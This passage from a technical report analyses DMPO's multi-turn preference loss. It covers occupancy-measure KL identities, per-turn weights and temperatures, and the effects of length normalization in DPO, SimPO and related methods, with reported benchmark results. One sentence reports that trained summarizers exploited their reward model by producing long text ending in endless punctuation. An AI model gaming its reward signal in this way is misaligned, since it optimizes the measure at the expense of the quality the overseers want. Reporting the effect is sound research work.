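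$$\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi \,\|\, d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho_k\Big] = \sum_{k=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{t=k}^{T}c_t\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho_k].$$

The last step collects the terms for each log-ratio. The sum in brackets is the combined share of turns $k$ to $T$, which equals the turn weight $\phi(k,T)$. The average log-ratio at a state is the KL divergence between the two policies there. Therefore

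$$\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi \,\|\, d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi(t,T)\;\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big],\qquad \phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^{t-1}-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

If every $\phi$ were 1, the right-hand side would be the penalty in session-level DPO's objective. The identity also holds for random replies, because the environment's probabilities cancel in the occupancy ratio.

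*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) treats discounting as random stopping. After each action the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$, and the occupancy measure is the distribution of the last state-action pair. In a conversation, that last pair contains everything that came before it. If a conversation of $T$ turns is cut off after a random turn, chosen with probabilities $c_1,\ldots,c_T$, the weight $\phi(t,T)$ is the probability that turn $t$ is kept. A penalty on occupancies is therefore a penalty on these shortened conversations.

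The table gives the weights for a conversation of five turns. For comparison, the last row gives ordinary discount factors.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi$, $\gamma \to 0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\phi$, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.484 | 0.226 | 0.097 | 0.032 |
| $\phi$, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1 | 0.756 | 0.536 | 0.338 | 0.160 |
| $\phi$, $\gamma \to 1$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
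| $\gamma^{t-1}$, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a departure from the reference policy at the last turn counts 16% as much as the same departure at the first. Shi and colleagues note that the loss reduces to single-turn DPO as $\gamma$ approaches 0. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights fall in even steps to $1/T$ at the last turn, so the loss does not reduce to session-level DPO.

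In long conversations, $\gamma^T$ becomes negligible and the weights approach the discount factors $\gamma^{t-1}$. With 50 turns and $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, the fifth turn has a weight of 0.654 and a discount factor of 0.656. The occupancy objective then becomes the ordinary discounted objective, except that the penalty is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as strong relative to the reward. The loss becomes the same discounted version of DPO that follows from the soft Bellman equations.

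### Where the two constraints do differ

In reinforcement learning, penalties on occupancies and penalties on policies differ when a state can be reached in more than one way, and *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) treats them as separate cases. Suppose a two-turn task has two openings that both lead to the same state, where only one action is possible. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the occupancy penalty gives the choice of opening a weight of one-half, because the second state is the same whichever opening the policy chose. In a conversation, the state includes the history, so different openings lead to different states and the weight is 1.

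The closest published result is in *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (Moulin and Neu, 2023), which proves that in infinite-horizon discounted processes, the occupancy KL is at most the discounted sum of the expected policy KLs. The proof first splits the occupancy KL into a state part and an action part, using a chain rule that also appears in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022). The flow constraint then implies that the state part is at most $\gamma$ times the whole occupancy KL. It can be smaller than that only where different paths lead to the same state. This never happens in a conversation, where each state is a full history, so the bound on the occupancy KL becomes an equality.

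*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes a similar reduction for a measure of how well training data cover a policy's behaviour. When each state is the text so far, covering all state-action pairs amounts to covering whole trajectories, because the last state contains the trajectory.

The collapse also explains why DMPO is easy to compute. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalizes occupancies in general environments and has to approximate their ratio, which can't be computed directly. DMPO doesn't need this approximation because its states are histories.

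*Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) shows that the usual policy penalty, the expected policy KL, is itself a divergence between occupancy measures, though not the KL divergence between them. Replacing a "policy constraint" with an "occupancy constraint" is therefore a smaller change than it sounds.

### What is left of the protection against compounding error?

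DMPO changes little by replacing the penalty in DPO's objective with an occupancy penalty. Shi and colleagues compare occupancy matching with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a policy only at the states an expert visited. But DPO's penalty already averages over the states that the trained model itself visits, and the identity shows that the occupancy penalty averages over the same states. Only the weights change, and they are lowest late in the conversation, when an agent is most likely to have strayed.

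The weights do penalize early departures from the reference model more than later ones. This might help if early mistakes do the most damage, but a developer could weight the turns of session-level DPO in the same way without using occupancy measures. There is also a reason not to favor early turns. Rafailov and colleagues use a KL penalty to keep the model near text on which the reward is accurate, and that purpose applies to the fifth turn as much as to the first.

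In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) applied occupancy matching to text generation and encountered the problem of returning to familiar states. In their simplest example, a model makes an error with probability $\epsilon$ at each token, and any error takes it outside the training data. With $\epsilon = 1\%$, it has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 tokens. They point out that after such an error there may be no natural continuation that resembles the data. A different divergence can't fix this, so they also give the model a backspace action, which deletes the previous token and lets the model return to the state it left. They also sample text from the model during training, so the loss covers its own errors. DMPO has no backspace action and doesn't sample from the model during training.

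An agent can easily undo some mistakes even when it can't delete the action itself. In WebShop, for example, opening the wrong product page does little harm if the agent can go back to the results. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measures this kind of recovery by the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When that amount is small, a learner can avoid the quadratic growth in error by asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, but DMPO never consults an expert in those states.

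Foster and colleagues also argue that compounding error is a smaller problem than the quadratic bound suggests. They study behavioural cloning with the log loss, the standard loss for fine-tuning language models. For a deterministic expert and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, the shortfall in total reward is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ is the number of expert trajectories. The number of steps doesn't appear. In Shi and colleagues' tasks, the total reward lies between 0 and 1 however long the run, so $R = 1$. The result assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates, which may be false for a 7-billion-parameter model imitating a stronger agent. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the shortfall did not grow with the horizon for a simulated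 walking robot or an Atari game. Their tests on text generation gave broadly the same answer, though less clearly.

### A sound derivation, with a different temperature at each turn

The identity suggests a simpler way to derive the loss. Write $\beta_t = \beta\,\phi(t,T)$ and treat it as the temperature at turn $t$. The objective is then

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

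where $r$ can already include any discount or scale factor. Suppose for now that every conversation has $T$ turns and that the history determines each reply. The soft Bellman equations are those of Rafailov and colleagues with $\beta_t$ in place of $\beta$, so

$$V(s_t) = \beta_t\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\,e^{Q(s_t,a)/\beta_t},\qquad r(s_t,a_t) = \beta_t\,\rho_t + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}).$$

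The values telescope as before:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi(t,T)\,\rho_t + V(s_1).$$

Trajectories with the same prompt share the same $V(s_1)$, so it cancels when we subtract their total rewards, which leaves DMPO's margin. So if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with these total rewards, and the comparisons cover every possible trajectory, the optimal policy minimizes the loss.

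A temperature may depend on the state but not on the model's next action. *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) already varied the temperature in soft Q-learning, lowering it at each state as training updated that state more often. That variation is a training schedule, whereas DMPO's weights are a permanent part of the objective.

Random replies again leave a transition-noise term, and Liu finds the same kind of leftover in the corresponding sum for endless processes.

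The requirement of equal lengths can be relaxed a little. The first turn has weight 1 whatever $T$ is, so its temperature is always $\beta$. From the second turn on, the temperature depends on $T$, so all continuations from any given state after the first turn must end at the same turn. Different first turns may lead to conversations of different lengths.

The earlier example with A, BC and BD meets this condition because A ends the conversation immediately and B leads to exactly one more turn. As before, let $\beta = 1$, with a utility of $\ln 2$ for BC and 0 for the others. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the weights are 1 for the first turn and 1/2 for the second.

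At the second turn, a temperature of 1/2 doubles the exponents, so the policy multiplies the reference probabilities of C and D by 4 and 1 instead of 2 and 1 and picks C with probability 0.8. The state after B has value $\tfrac12\ln 2.5 \approx 0.458$. At the first turn, A and B have weights 0.5 and $0.5\,e^{0.458} \approx 0.791$, which normalize to probabilities of 0.387 and 0.613.

| Policy | A | BC | BD | C, once B is chosen |
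|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Session-level DPO | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.667 |
| DMPO, weights 1 and 1/2 | 0.387 | 0.490 | 0.123 | 0.8 |

The DMPO margin of BC over A is $0.203 + \tfrac12(0.470) + 0.255 = 0.693$, which equals $\ln 2$, as expected. The loss recovers the optimum of its own objective, but that optimum differs from session-level DPO's. B becomes slightly more likely because the weaker penalty at the second turn makes the state after B more valuable.

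### Smaller gradients, larger moves

Shi and colleagues prove that DMPO "assigns higher weights to state-action pairs at early steps". They prove it from the gradient, in which each turn's contribution is multiplied by $\phi(t,T)$. A reader might conclude that DMPO changes the model mostly at the early turns. At the optimum, however, the opposite tends to happen. The log-ratio there is

$$\rho_t = \frac{Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)}{\beta\,\phi(t,T)},$$

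so the same advantage moves the policy further when the weight is smaller. In the example, the odds of C over D rise from 2 to 1 under session-level DPO to 4 to 1 under DMPO.

The same thing happens in single-turn DPO when a developer lowers $\beta$. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) derives the optimum for a uniform reference policy and a separate parameter for each response. At that optimum, $\beta$ times each response's parameter equals its reward plus a constant, so halving $\beta$ doubles the differences between the parameters.

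Both effects have the same cause. The loss is lowest at a certain margin, and each unit of log-ratio at a late turn adds little to that margin. Each gradient step therefore changes the late turn only slightly, but reaching the margin takes a large total change. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the smallest value Shi and colleagues tried, the second turn in the example has a weight of 1/11, so the optimal odds of C over D are $2^{11}$ to 1, or 2,048 to 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the optimal probability of C approaches 1, while the training signal for that choice approaches 0.

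Training can take a very long time to reach the optimum. Suppose it compares only BC with BD, using plain gradient descent with small steps and one parameter for the choice between C and D. The weight $\phi$ scales both the gradient and the conversion of the parameter into a margin, so the margin approaches its target at a speed proportional to $\phi^2$. This takes four times as long with a weight of 1/2 as with a weight of 1, and 39 times as long with a weight of 0.160. These figures are only a rough guide, because real models share parameters between turns and Shi and colleagues use an optimizer that rescales gradients. Still, a developer who lowers $\gamma$ to protect the model from noisy late turns is relying on training to stop well before the optimum.

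In ETO's data, where the trajectory with the higher reward wins every comparison, the loss may have no finite optimum, because it can always fall further as the margins grow. How much training changes the policy at each turn then depends on the gradients and on when training stops, so Shi and colleagues' description probably fits their own experiments better.

The scale of the utility also matters. The example assumes that people compare total utilities, whereas DMPO's preference model uses averages. With $\gamma$ close to 1, averaging halves the utility of BC and leaves A and BD at 0. The optimum becomes 0.449 for A, 0.367 for BC and 0.184 for BD. The model then picks C two-thirds of the time after B, as under session-level DPO, but the first-turn probabilities change less, so the late turn still changes more relative to the early one.

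### When the model chooses the length

The derivation fails if the model can choose whether to stop or continue after the first turn. Suppose the model has only one possible opening. At the second turn, it either stops, giving $T = 2$, or continues to a third turn where it again has only one option, giving $T = 3$. The utilities are equal, the reference policy stops half the time and continues half the time, and $\beta = 1$.

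With $\gamma$ close to 1, the second turn's weight is 1/2 if the model stops and 2/3 if it continues. Let $p$ be the probability of stopping. Averaging the weighted log-ratios gives a penalty of

$$\tfrac12\,p\,\ln(2p) + \tfrac23\,(1-p)\,\ln\big(2(1-p)\big).$$

Because the utilities are equal, the best policy is the one with the smallest penalty. That policy stops 57% of the time, and its penalty is about −0.006. A KL divergence can't be negative, but this penalty is, so it slightly rewards the model for departing from the reference policy.

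DMPO's loss gives a different answer. With equal utilities, each option wins half the comparisons, so the fitted margin is zero:

$$\tfrac12\ln(2p) - \tfrac23\ln\big(2(1-p)\big) = 0.$$

The only solution is $p = 0.5$. The loss therefore does not minimize the length-weighted penalty.

The mismatch arises because the derivative of $p\ln p$ is $\ln p + 1$. When both options have the same weight, the extra 1s cancel. Here they contribute 1/2 for stopping and 2/3 for continuing, and the loss has no terms that correspond to them.

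In this case the loss gives the more sensible result, since neither option is preferable. But it isn't neutral about length when the utilities differ. The fitted policy stops 84% of the time if stopping is better by 1, and continues 86% of the time if continuing is better by 1. Session-level DPO chooses the better option 73% of the time in both cases.

The agents in Shi and colleagues' experiments have this kind of choice. A WebShop agent can buy the first plausible item, which ends the run, or keep looking.

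The loss would be exact again for deterministic replies if the trainer computed $\phi$ from one maximum length for all trajectories and treated shorter ones as padded with empty turns, as Xiong and colleagues do. The weight would then depend only on the turn number, so stopping and continuing would both have a weight of 2/3 in the example. This version doesn't divide by each trajectory's own length, because there is no constant $Z$ for that division to cancel.

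## What does dividing by length change?

Researchers use "length normalization" for at least three changes to a preference loss. DMPO normalizes the rewards in its preference model for length, which changes the assumption about how people judge. Other methods divide the sum of log-ratios by length, which weakens the penalty for departing from the reference policy in long trajectories. Others subtract a penalty for each token, which changes what counts as a good response. These changes can push a model in opposite directions on the same preference pair. Results without a named source are again this report's own calculations.

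### Three operations under one name

To average the log-ratios is to use the margin

$$\beta\left(\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\rho_t^w - \frac{1}{T_l}\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\rho_t^l\right).$$

DMPO's loss does not average the log-ratios over turns, although its preference model averages the rewards. The log-ratio for turn $t$ has weight $\phi(t,T)$. The weights of an average sum to 1, but as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the sum of these weights approaches $(T+1)/2$, which is 5.5 for 10 turns and 10.5 for 20. With a smaller $\gamma$, the sum still grows with length but levels off at $1/(1-\gamma)$.

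Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) proposed the length penalty in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, give its margin as

$$\beta\,(\rho^w - \rho^l) + \alpha\,(|y^w| - |y^l|),$$

where $\rho$ is the log-ratio of a whole response and $|y|$ is its number of tokens. The plus sign looks wrong for a penalty, but it is right. Suppose people's preferences follow $u$ and the developer wants the model to maximize $u - \alpha|y|$. The optimal policy then has $\beta\rho = u - \alpha|y|$ plus a constant. Solving for $u$, which is what the preferences reveal, moves the penalty to the other side.

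| Loss | Weight on turn $t$ | Total weight, 10 turns | Total weight, 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session-level DPO | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 1, plus a separate term for length | 10 | 20 |
| DMPO, $\gamma \to 1$ | $(T-t+1)/T$ | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| DMPO, $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\phi(t,T)$ | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Averaged DPO | $1/T$ | 1 | 1 |

Published names do not follow these distinctions. In *Tulu 3* (2024), "length-normalized DPO" means averaging. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) uses "Length-normed DPO" for Park and colleagues' penalty. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls the ordinary DPO objective "inherently length-normalized" but uses the averaged version for training. Ordinary DPO is not normalized in any of the three senses. Meng and colleagues make the weaker, more defensible claim that dividing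 by the reference model's probability offsets part of the effect of length.

### Equal lengths only rescale β

If both trajectories in every comparison have $T$ turns, the averaged margin is

$$\beta\left(\frac1T\sum_t\rho_t^w - \frac1T\sum_t\rho_t^l\right) = \frac{\beta}{T}\left(\sum_t\rho_t^w - \sum_t\rho_t^l\right).$$

When both trajectories in a pair have length $T$, dividing by length gives session-level DPO with temperature $\beta/T$, so the optimum and gradients are the same. With $T=10$, averaging at $\beta=1$ is the same as summing at $\beta=0.1$. If some prompts lead to longer trajectories, the only effect of averaging is a weaker penalty on those prompts.

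The values of $\beta$ that researchers choose fit this rule well. In *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. Their best $\beta$ was 0.1 for summed DPO and 3 for averaged DPO. For IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, the best values were 0.01 and 0.3. Both ratios are 30 (the paper's text gives ten), and the summaries averaged about 35 to 70 tokens. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0, a factor of 400, when they normalized their loss. Their responses were about 360 tokens long.

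So comparing a summed loss with an averaged one at the same $\beta$ mostly compares a strong penalty with a very weak one. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance* used $\beta=0.1$ for every method except SimPO, which averages, because SimPO's performance collapsed at that value with three epochs of training.

### Unequal lengths can reverse a pair

Let $\beta=1$. Suppose the preferred trajectory has 4 turns and its log-ratios sum to 2.0, while the rejected one has 10 turns and a sum of 3.0. The summed margin used in session-level DPO is $2.0-3.0=-1.0$, which ranks the rejected trajectory higher. Dividing each sum by its number of turns gives 0.5 and 0.3, so the averaged margin is $+0.2$ and the preferred trajectory ranks higher. Changing $\beta$ cannot remove this disagreement, because it rescales the margins without changing their signs.

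In the gradient, each loss weights a pair by the probability that the model assigns to the wrong order, which is 0.73 for the sum and 0.45 for the average. A length penalty of $\alpha=0.1$ per turn makes the margin $-1.6$ and the weight 0.83. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards the short preferred trajectory harder than the sum does, while averaging pushes it less. If the log-ratios are spread evenly over the turns and $\gamma$ is close to 1, DMPO's margin is $1.25-1.65=-0.4$, which is also negative, like the sum's.

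Averaging also makes the loss depend on what counts as a step. Suppose an agent adds six turns to the original four, and the trained model and the reference policy agree exactly on the new turns. Their log-ratios are zero, so the sum stays at 2.0, but the average falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The padding that Xiong and colleagues use to equalize lengths would therefore change an averaged loss but not a summed one. Averaging over tokens also gives a different loss from averaging over turns, although summing over either gives the same total.

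### What the averaged loss learns

Suppose that the history determines each reply, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with total utilities $u(\tau)$, and that there are unlimited comparisons covering every trajectory. The averaged loss is lowest when its margins equal the differences in utility. Writing $\rho(\tau)$ for the sum of a trajectory's log-ratios, this requires $\beta\rho(\tau)/T = u(\tau)-c$ for some constant $c$ that depends only on the prompt. Therefore

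$$\pi(\tau) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,\exp\left(\frac{T\,(u(\tau)-c)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \sum_\tau \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,\exp\left(\frac{T\,(u(\tau)-c)}{\beta}\right)=1.$$

The sum falls steadily as $c$ rises, so exactly one $c$ satisfies the second equation. The KL-regularized optimum is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{(u(\tau)-\beta\log Z)/\beta}$, with no factor of $T$ in the exponent. Averaging in effect gives each trajectory its own temperature, $\beta/T$.

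Suppose the reference policy produces two trajectories equally often, and $\beta=1$. One has a single turn and utility 0, and the other has four turns and utility 0.5. The constant is then $c=0.426$, and the long trajectory gets probability 0.67, compared with 0.62 at the KL-regularized optimum. If the utilities are swapped, the long trajectory gets 0.28 instead of 0.38. If the utilities are equal, each trajectory stays at 0.5. With two trajectories, then, averaging exaggerates the effect of differences in utility without favoring either length.

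With more trajectories, a preference for length appears. Suppose an agent can succeed or fail, in four turns or in eight, and the reference policy produces each of the four outcomes a quarter of the time. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. With $\beta=4$, the averaged optimum is:

| | Four turns | Eight turns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.342 | 0.468 |
| Failure | 0.126 | 0.063 |

With length normalization, the agent learns to take the longer route to success more often, although both routes are worth the same. Session-level DPO would make them equally likely at any $\beta$. The longer route becomes more likely because successes lie above $c$, and the factor $T$ multiplies the distance from $c$. A developer who normalizes to discourage long runs could get longer successful ones.

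The averaged loss nevertheless has an objective that it optimizes exactly:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(\tau)] - \beta\sum_\tau\frac1T\left[\pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} - \pi(\tau) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\right].$$

The bracket is zero where the two policies agree and positive elsewhere. Its last two terms remove the extra 1s that prevented DMPO's loss from matching a length-weighted KL penalty. The loss is therefore sound for that penalty, in the sense defined at the start. Few developers would choose the penalty deliberately, though, because it lets long trajectories drift further than short ones.

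Grinsztajn and colleagues derive the same loss differently. They define an operator that raises each response's probability to the power $1/|y|$ and renormalizes. They apply it to the reference policy, solve the usual KL-regularized problem, and then undo the operator. Their loss is correct, but the inverse they print, which raises probabilities to the power $|y|$ and renormalizes, does not undo the operator when lengths differ. In the two-trajectory example, applying the operator and then the printed inverse changes a reference policy of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.71 and 0.29. The correct inverse puts the normalizing constant inside the power, which gives the formula with $c$ above.

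### If people judge averages

The result changes if people compare average utilities, as DMPO assumes. The averaged loss is then lowest when $\beta\rho(\tau)/T = u(\tau)/T - c$, so

$$\pi(\tau)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,\exp\left(\frac{u(\tau)-cT}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the KL-regularized optimum with a cost of $c$ per turn. The developer doesn't choose the cost, because normalization fixes it, but it has a clear meaning. It equals the highest achievable value of

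$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[T]}.$$

To see why, suppose each turn reduces the utility by $\lambda$. After subtracting the KL penalty as well, the highest achievable value is $\beta\log\sum_\tau\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{(u-\lambda T)/\beta}$. Some policy reaches the ratio $\lambda$ exactly when this value is at least zero. At the largest such $\lambda$, the value is zero, which is the equation that determines $c$.

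In the two-trajectory example, $c$ is 0.102 and the long trajectory gets 0.55. The loss is again sound, but for a developer who wants the most utility per turn. That goal suits an agent that starts a new task as soon as it finishes the last one. It is a poor fit for an agent with one bug to fix, because an extra turn that finds the bug is worth taking even if it lowers the average.

Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, also connects length normalization with average reward, presenting normalization as a correction for biased labels. Language models that annotate preference data tend to favour long answers, so she writes the annotator's reward as $|y|\,r^\star$ and aims to recover $r^\star$. She sets $r^\star$ equal to the average log-probability of the response. But multiplying both sides by $|y|$ makes the total log-probability equal to $|y|\,r^\star$, which is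 the biased reward again. The loss fixes only differences, so a constant penalty per token can remain, and that is the only correction for length in the trained model. Malladi calls the derivation "hand-wavy" and says she worked backwards from the result.

### Why normalization helps SimPO

SimPO averages log-probabilities without a reference model. Its margin is

$$\frac{\beta}{|y^w|}\log\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^l|}\log\pi_\theta(y^l\mid x)-m,$$

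where $m$ is a fixed target by which the preferred response should win. (Meng and colleagues write $\gamma$ for $m$, which has nothing to do with discounting.) They give two reasons for averaging. The average log-probability approximates what a model maximizes when it generates text, and summed log-probabilities fall with length, so a long preferred response would need inflated probabilities to win.

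SimPO's score is the model's own average log-probability, so it has no partition function to eliminate, although Shi and colleagues attribute SimPO's success to eliminating one. In losses that do have a partition function, it cancels when two single-turn responses are compared. DMPO's weighting also leaves a single-turn response unchanged, since $\phi(1,1)=1$. Treating every token as a turn doesn't reproduce SimPO, because DMPO's weights then decline along the response instead of being equal.

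A better explanation is that the loss has no reference model. Suppose all texts are equally good. Without normalization, the loss is lowest when every text has the same probability. With $V$ possible tokens there are $V^n$ texts of length $n$, so almost all the probability goes to texts of the maximum length. DPO avoids this because its reference policy already makes very long texts improbable. Averaging instead makes a text's log-probability proportional to its length, so each extra token lowers the text's probability by the same factor. If texts can be any length, the total probability of each length is then half that of the length before. Real preferences are not so uniform, but the example shows why a loss without a reference model needs some control on length.

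Meng and colleagues tested SimPO with and without length normalization on two versions of Mistral 7B. They mainly measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is the percentage of 805 comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo that a model wins, adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Mistral-Base, win rate | Average length | Mistral-Instruct, win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
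| DPO | 15.1 | 1,477 | 26.8 | 1,808 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 1,868 | 32.1 | 2,193 |
| SimPO without normalization | 11.9 | 2,345 | 19.1 | 2,067 |

Without length normalization, SimPO scored well below DPO and produced long, repetitive text. Its answers became longer on Arena-Hard for both models, but slightly shorter on AlpacaEval for Mistral-Instruct.

Adding length normalization to DPO, which keeps the reference model, had a much smaller effect. Meng and colleagues report a significant improvement only for Mistral-Base, whose preference data have a strong length bias. They found no benefit for Mistral-Instruct, whose preferred and rejected responses have similar lengths. This is expected because averaging over equal lengths only rescales $\beta$.

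They also tested Park and colleagues' length penalty on four models, and it made AlpacaEval answers 1–10% shorter than DPO's on all of them. The length-controlled win rate changed by +2.3, +0.5, −0.6 and +0.8 points. A raw win rate in these tests has a standard deviation of about one point, so only the first change looks like more than noise.

### Later tests of averaging

SimPO's 2024 results depended partly on data quality. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the data for Llama-3-Instruct with a stronger reward model, DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5%. SimPO still led on length-controlled win rate, 53.7% to 48.2%, because its answers were shorter.

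Grinsztajn and colleagues compared summed and averaged DPO on Llama2-7B, each at its best $\beta$. Early in training, the averaged version got a higher reward for summaries of the same length. Later, its summaries grew longer than those of summed DPO, and some ended in endless punctuation. Both versions exploited the reward model in this way, but the averaged one did it more. The same reward model ranked the training pairs and scored the results, so the early advantage has no independent confirmation.

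For *Tulu 3*, a family of open models from November 2024, the developers tried DPO, SimPO and averaged DPO. Only averaged DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall, and they used it for the final models. *When Data is the Algorithm* followed their recommendation a year later, with $\beta=5$ for most of its models. Averaged DPO has thus become a convention in some open training recipes, but a result on single responses is weak evidence about whole conversations, whose lengths can differ much more.

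SimPO's early lead over DPO has not held up everywhere. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained the same model on the same data with each method, and the average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with DPO and 62.4 with SimPO. Most of the gap comes from AlpacaEval 2, where DPO scored 36.1 and SimPO 28.4. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (ICML 2026) compared methods using the same training stages and the same tuning parameter, and found that the exact score an algorithm uses was not the main difference between them. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (ICML 2026) uses length-normalized probabilities for another purpose, adding a term that keeps their total steady to stop training from making both responses less likely.

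### Averaging inside each turn

Agents' messages vary greatly in length. In a summed loss, a 200-token program has ten times as many terms as a 20-token question. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) averages over the tokens of each turn, so that both messages count equally. It uses a Bradley-Terry loss on whole trajectories to train a critic, a language model that scores each turn by its mean log-probability. The critic receives information that the agent doesn't, such as the reference solution, and its scores serve as turn-by-turn rewards for training the agent.

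This kind of averaging is compatible with the telescoping argument. Assume that the turn scores use log-ratios and add up over the trajectory, and let $L_t$ be the number of tokens in turn $t$. At each state, working backwards from the end, choose $c(s_t)$ so that the probabilities of the possible turns sum to one. Then

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\frac{\beta}{L_t}\,\rho_t+c(s_t)-c(s_{t+1}),$$

and the constants cancel between neighbouring turns as soft values do. The soft value itself would not work here, because it assumes one temperature per state, whereas $\beta/L_t$ depends on the message the model chooses. Deterministic replies are still necessary.

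Zhou and colleagues tested SWEET-RL on ColBench, in which an agent spends up to ten rounds working with a simulated person on a Python function or a web page. The simulated person can see the target and answers the agent's questions or describes what is wrong. The agent succeeds at a programming task if its function passes ten hidden unit tests. SWEET-RL improved success and win rates by 6 percentage points over the best competing multi-turn methods, and Llama-3.1-8B trained with it matched GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues also found that scoring turns by mean log-probability generalized better than the usual approach of adding a new output layer to predict value. The 6-point gain comes from the whole method, including the critic's extra information, so it doesn't show how much the averaging contributed.

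### Weights that depend on the whole response

Huang and colleagues replace equal weights with weights based on content. They prompt the reference model to choose the better of the two responses with a single token, and measure the attention from that token to each token of the responses. They do this with the responses in both orders, average the results, and normalize so that the weights $a^t$ of each response sum to 1. The score of a response is then $\beta|y|\sum_t a^t\rho_t$. The factor $|y|$ makes the total weight the same as in DPO, so the loss redistributes weight without normalizing for length.

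In Huang and colleagues' derivation, the weight of an early token depends on tokens that the model has not yet written. DMPO's turn weights have the same problem when the model can choose the length. The objective has a token-weighted KL penalty, but the formula they give for its solution is not the true optimum. They acknowledge this, call their solution "near-optimal", and bound its distance from the optimum. The bound is small only if the weights are almost uniform. In their data for Llama-3-Instruct, a preferred response has about 357 tokens and its highest weight averages 0.09, about 33 times the uniform weight. With those values, the bound is below 1, the largest possible distance, only if no token's log-ratio exceeds about 0.00002, so in practice it guarantees nothing.

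A second difficulty is that a response's weights also depend on the response it is compared with. The same response would get different weights in different comparisons, so it would not have the single reward that the Bradley-Terry model requires. This conflict doesn't appear in the training data because each prompt contributes only one pair.

They ran an unusually clean test of normalization by removing the factor $|y|$ and raising $\beta$ to 2.0, close to the 1.8 that would keep the average penalty the same. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and the other columns are win rates in percent.

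| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 33.6 | 32.6 | 6.78 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 49.0 | 44.7 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| Attention weights | 60.8 | 58.3 | 7.19 | 52.1 |
| Attention weights, normalized by length | 62.0 | 55.7 | 6.79 | 44.6 |

Normalization lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7.5 points and the MT-Bench score by 0.4, and slightly raised the length-controlled score. Huang and colleagues suggest that the normalized loss maximizes the average reward per token, even when that lowers the total reward. With equal token weights, this explanation would be right if the preferences followed average rewards. If the preferences followed total rewards, the loss would still maximize total utility, but with a weaker penalty on longer responses.

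## Can the soft Bellman equation be trained on directly across turns?

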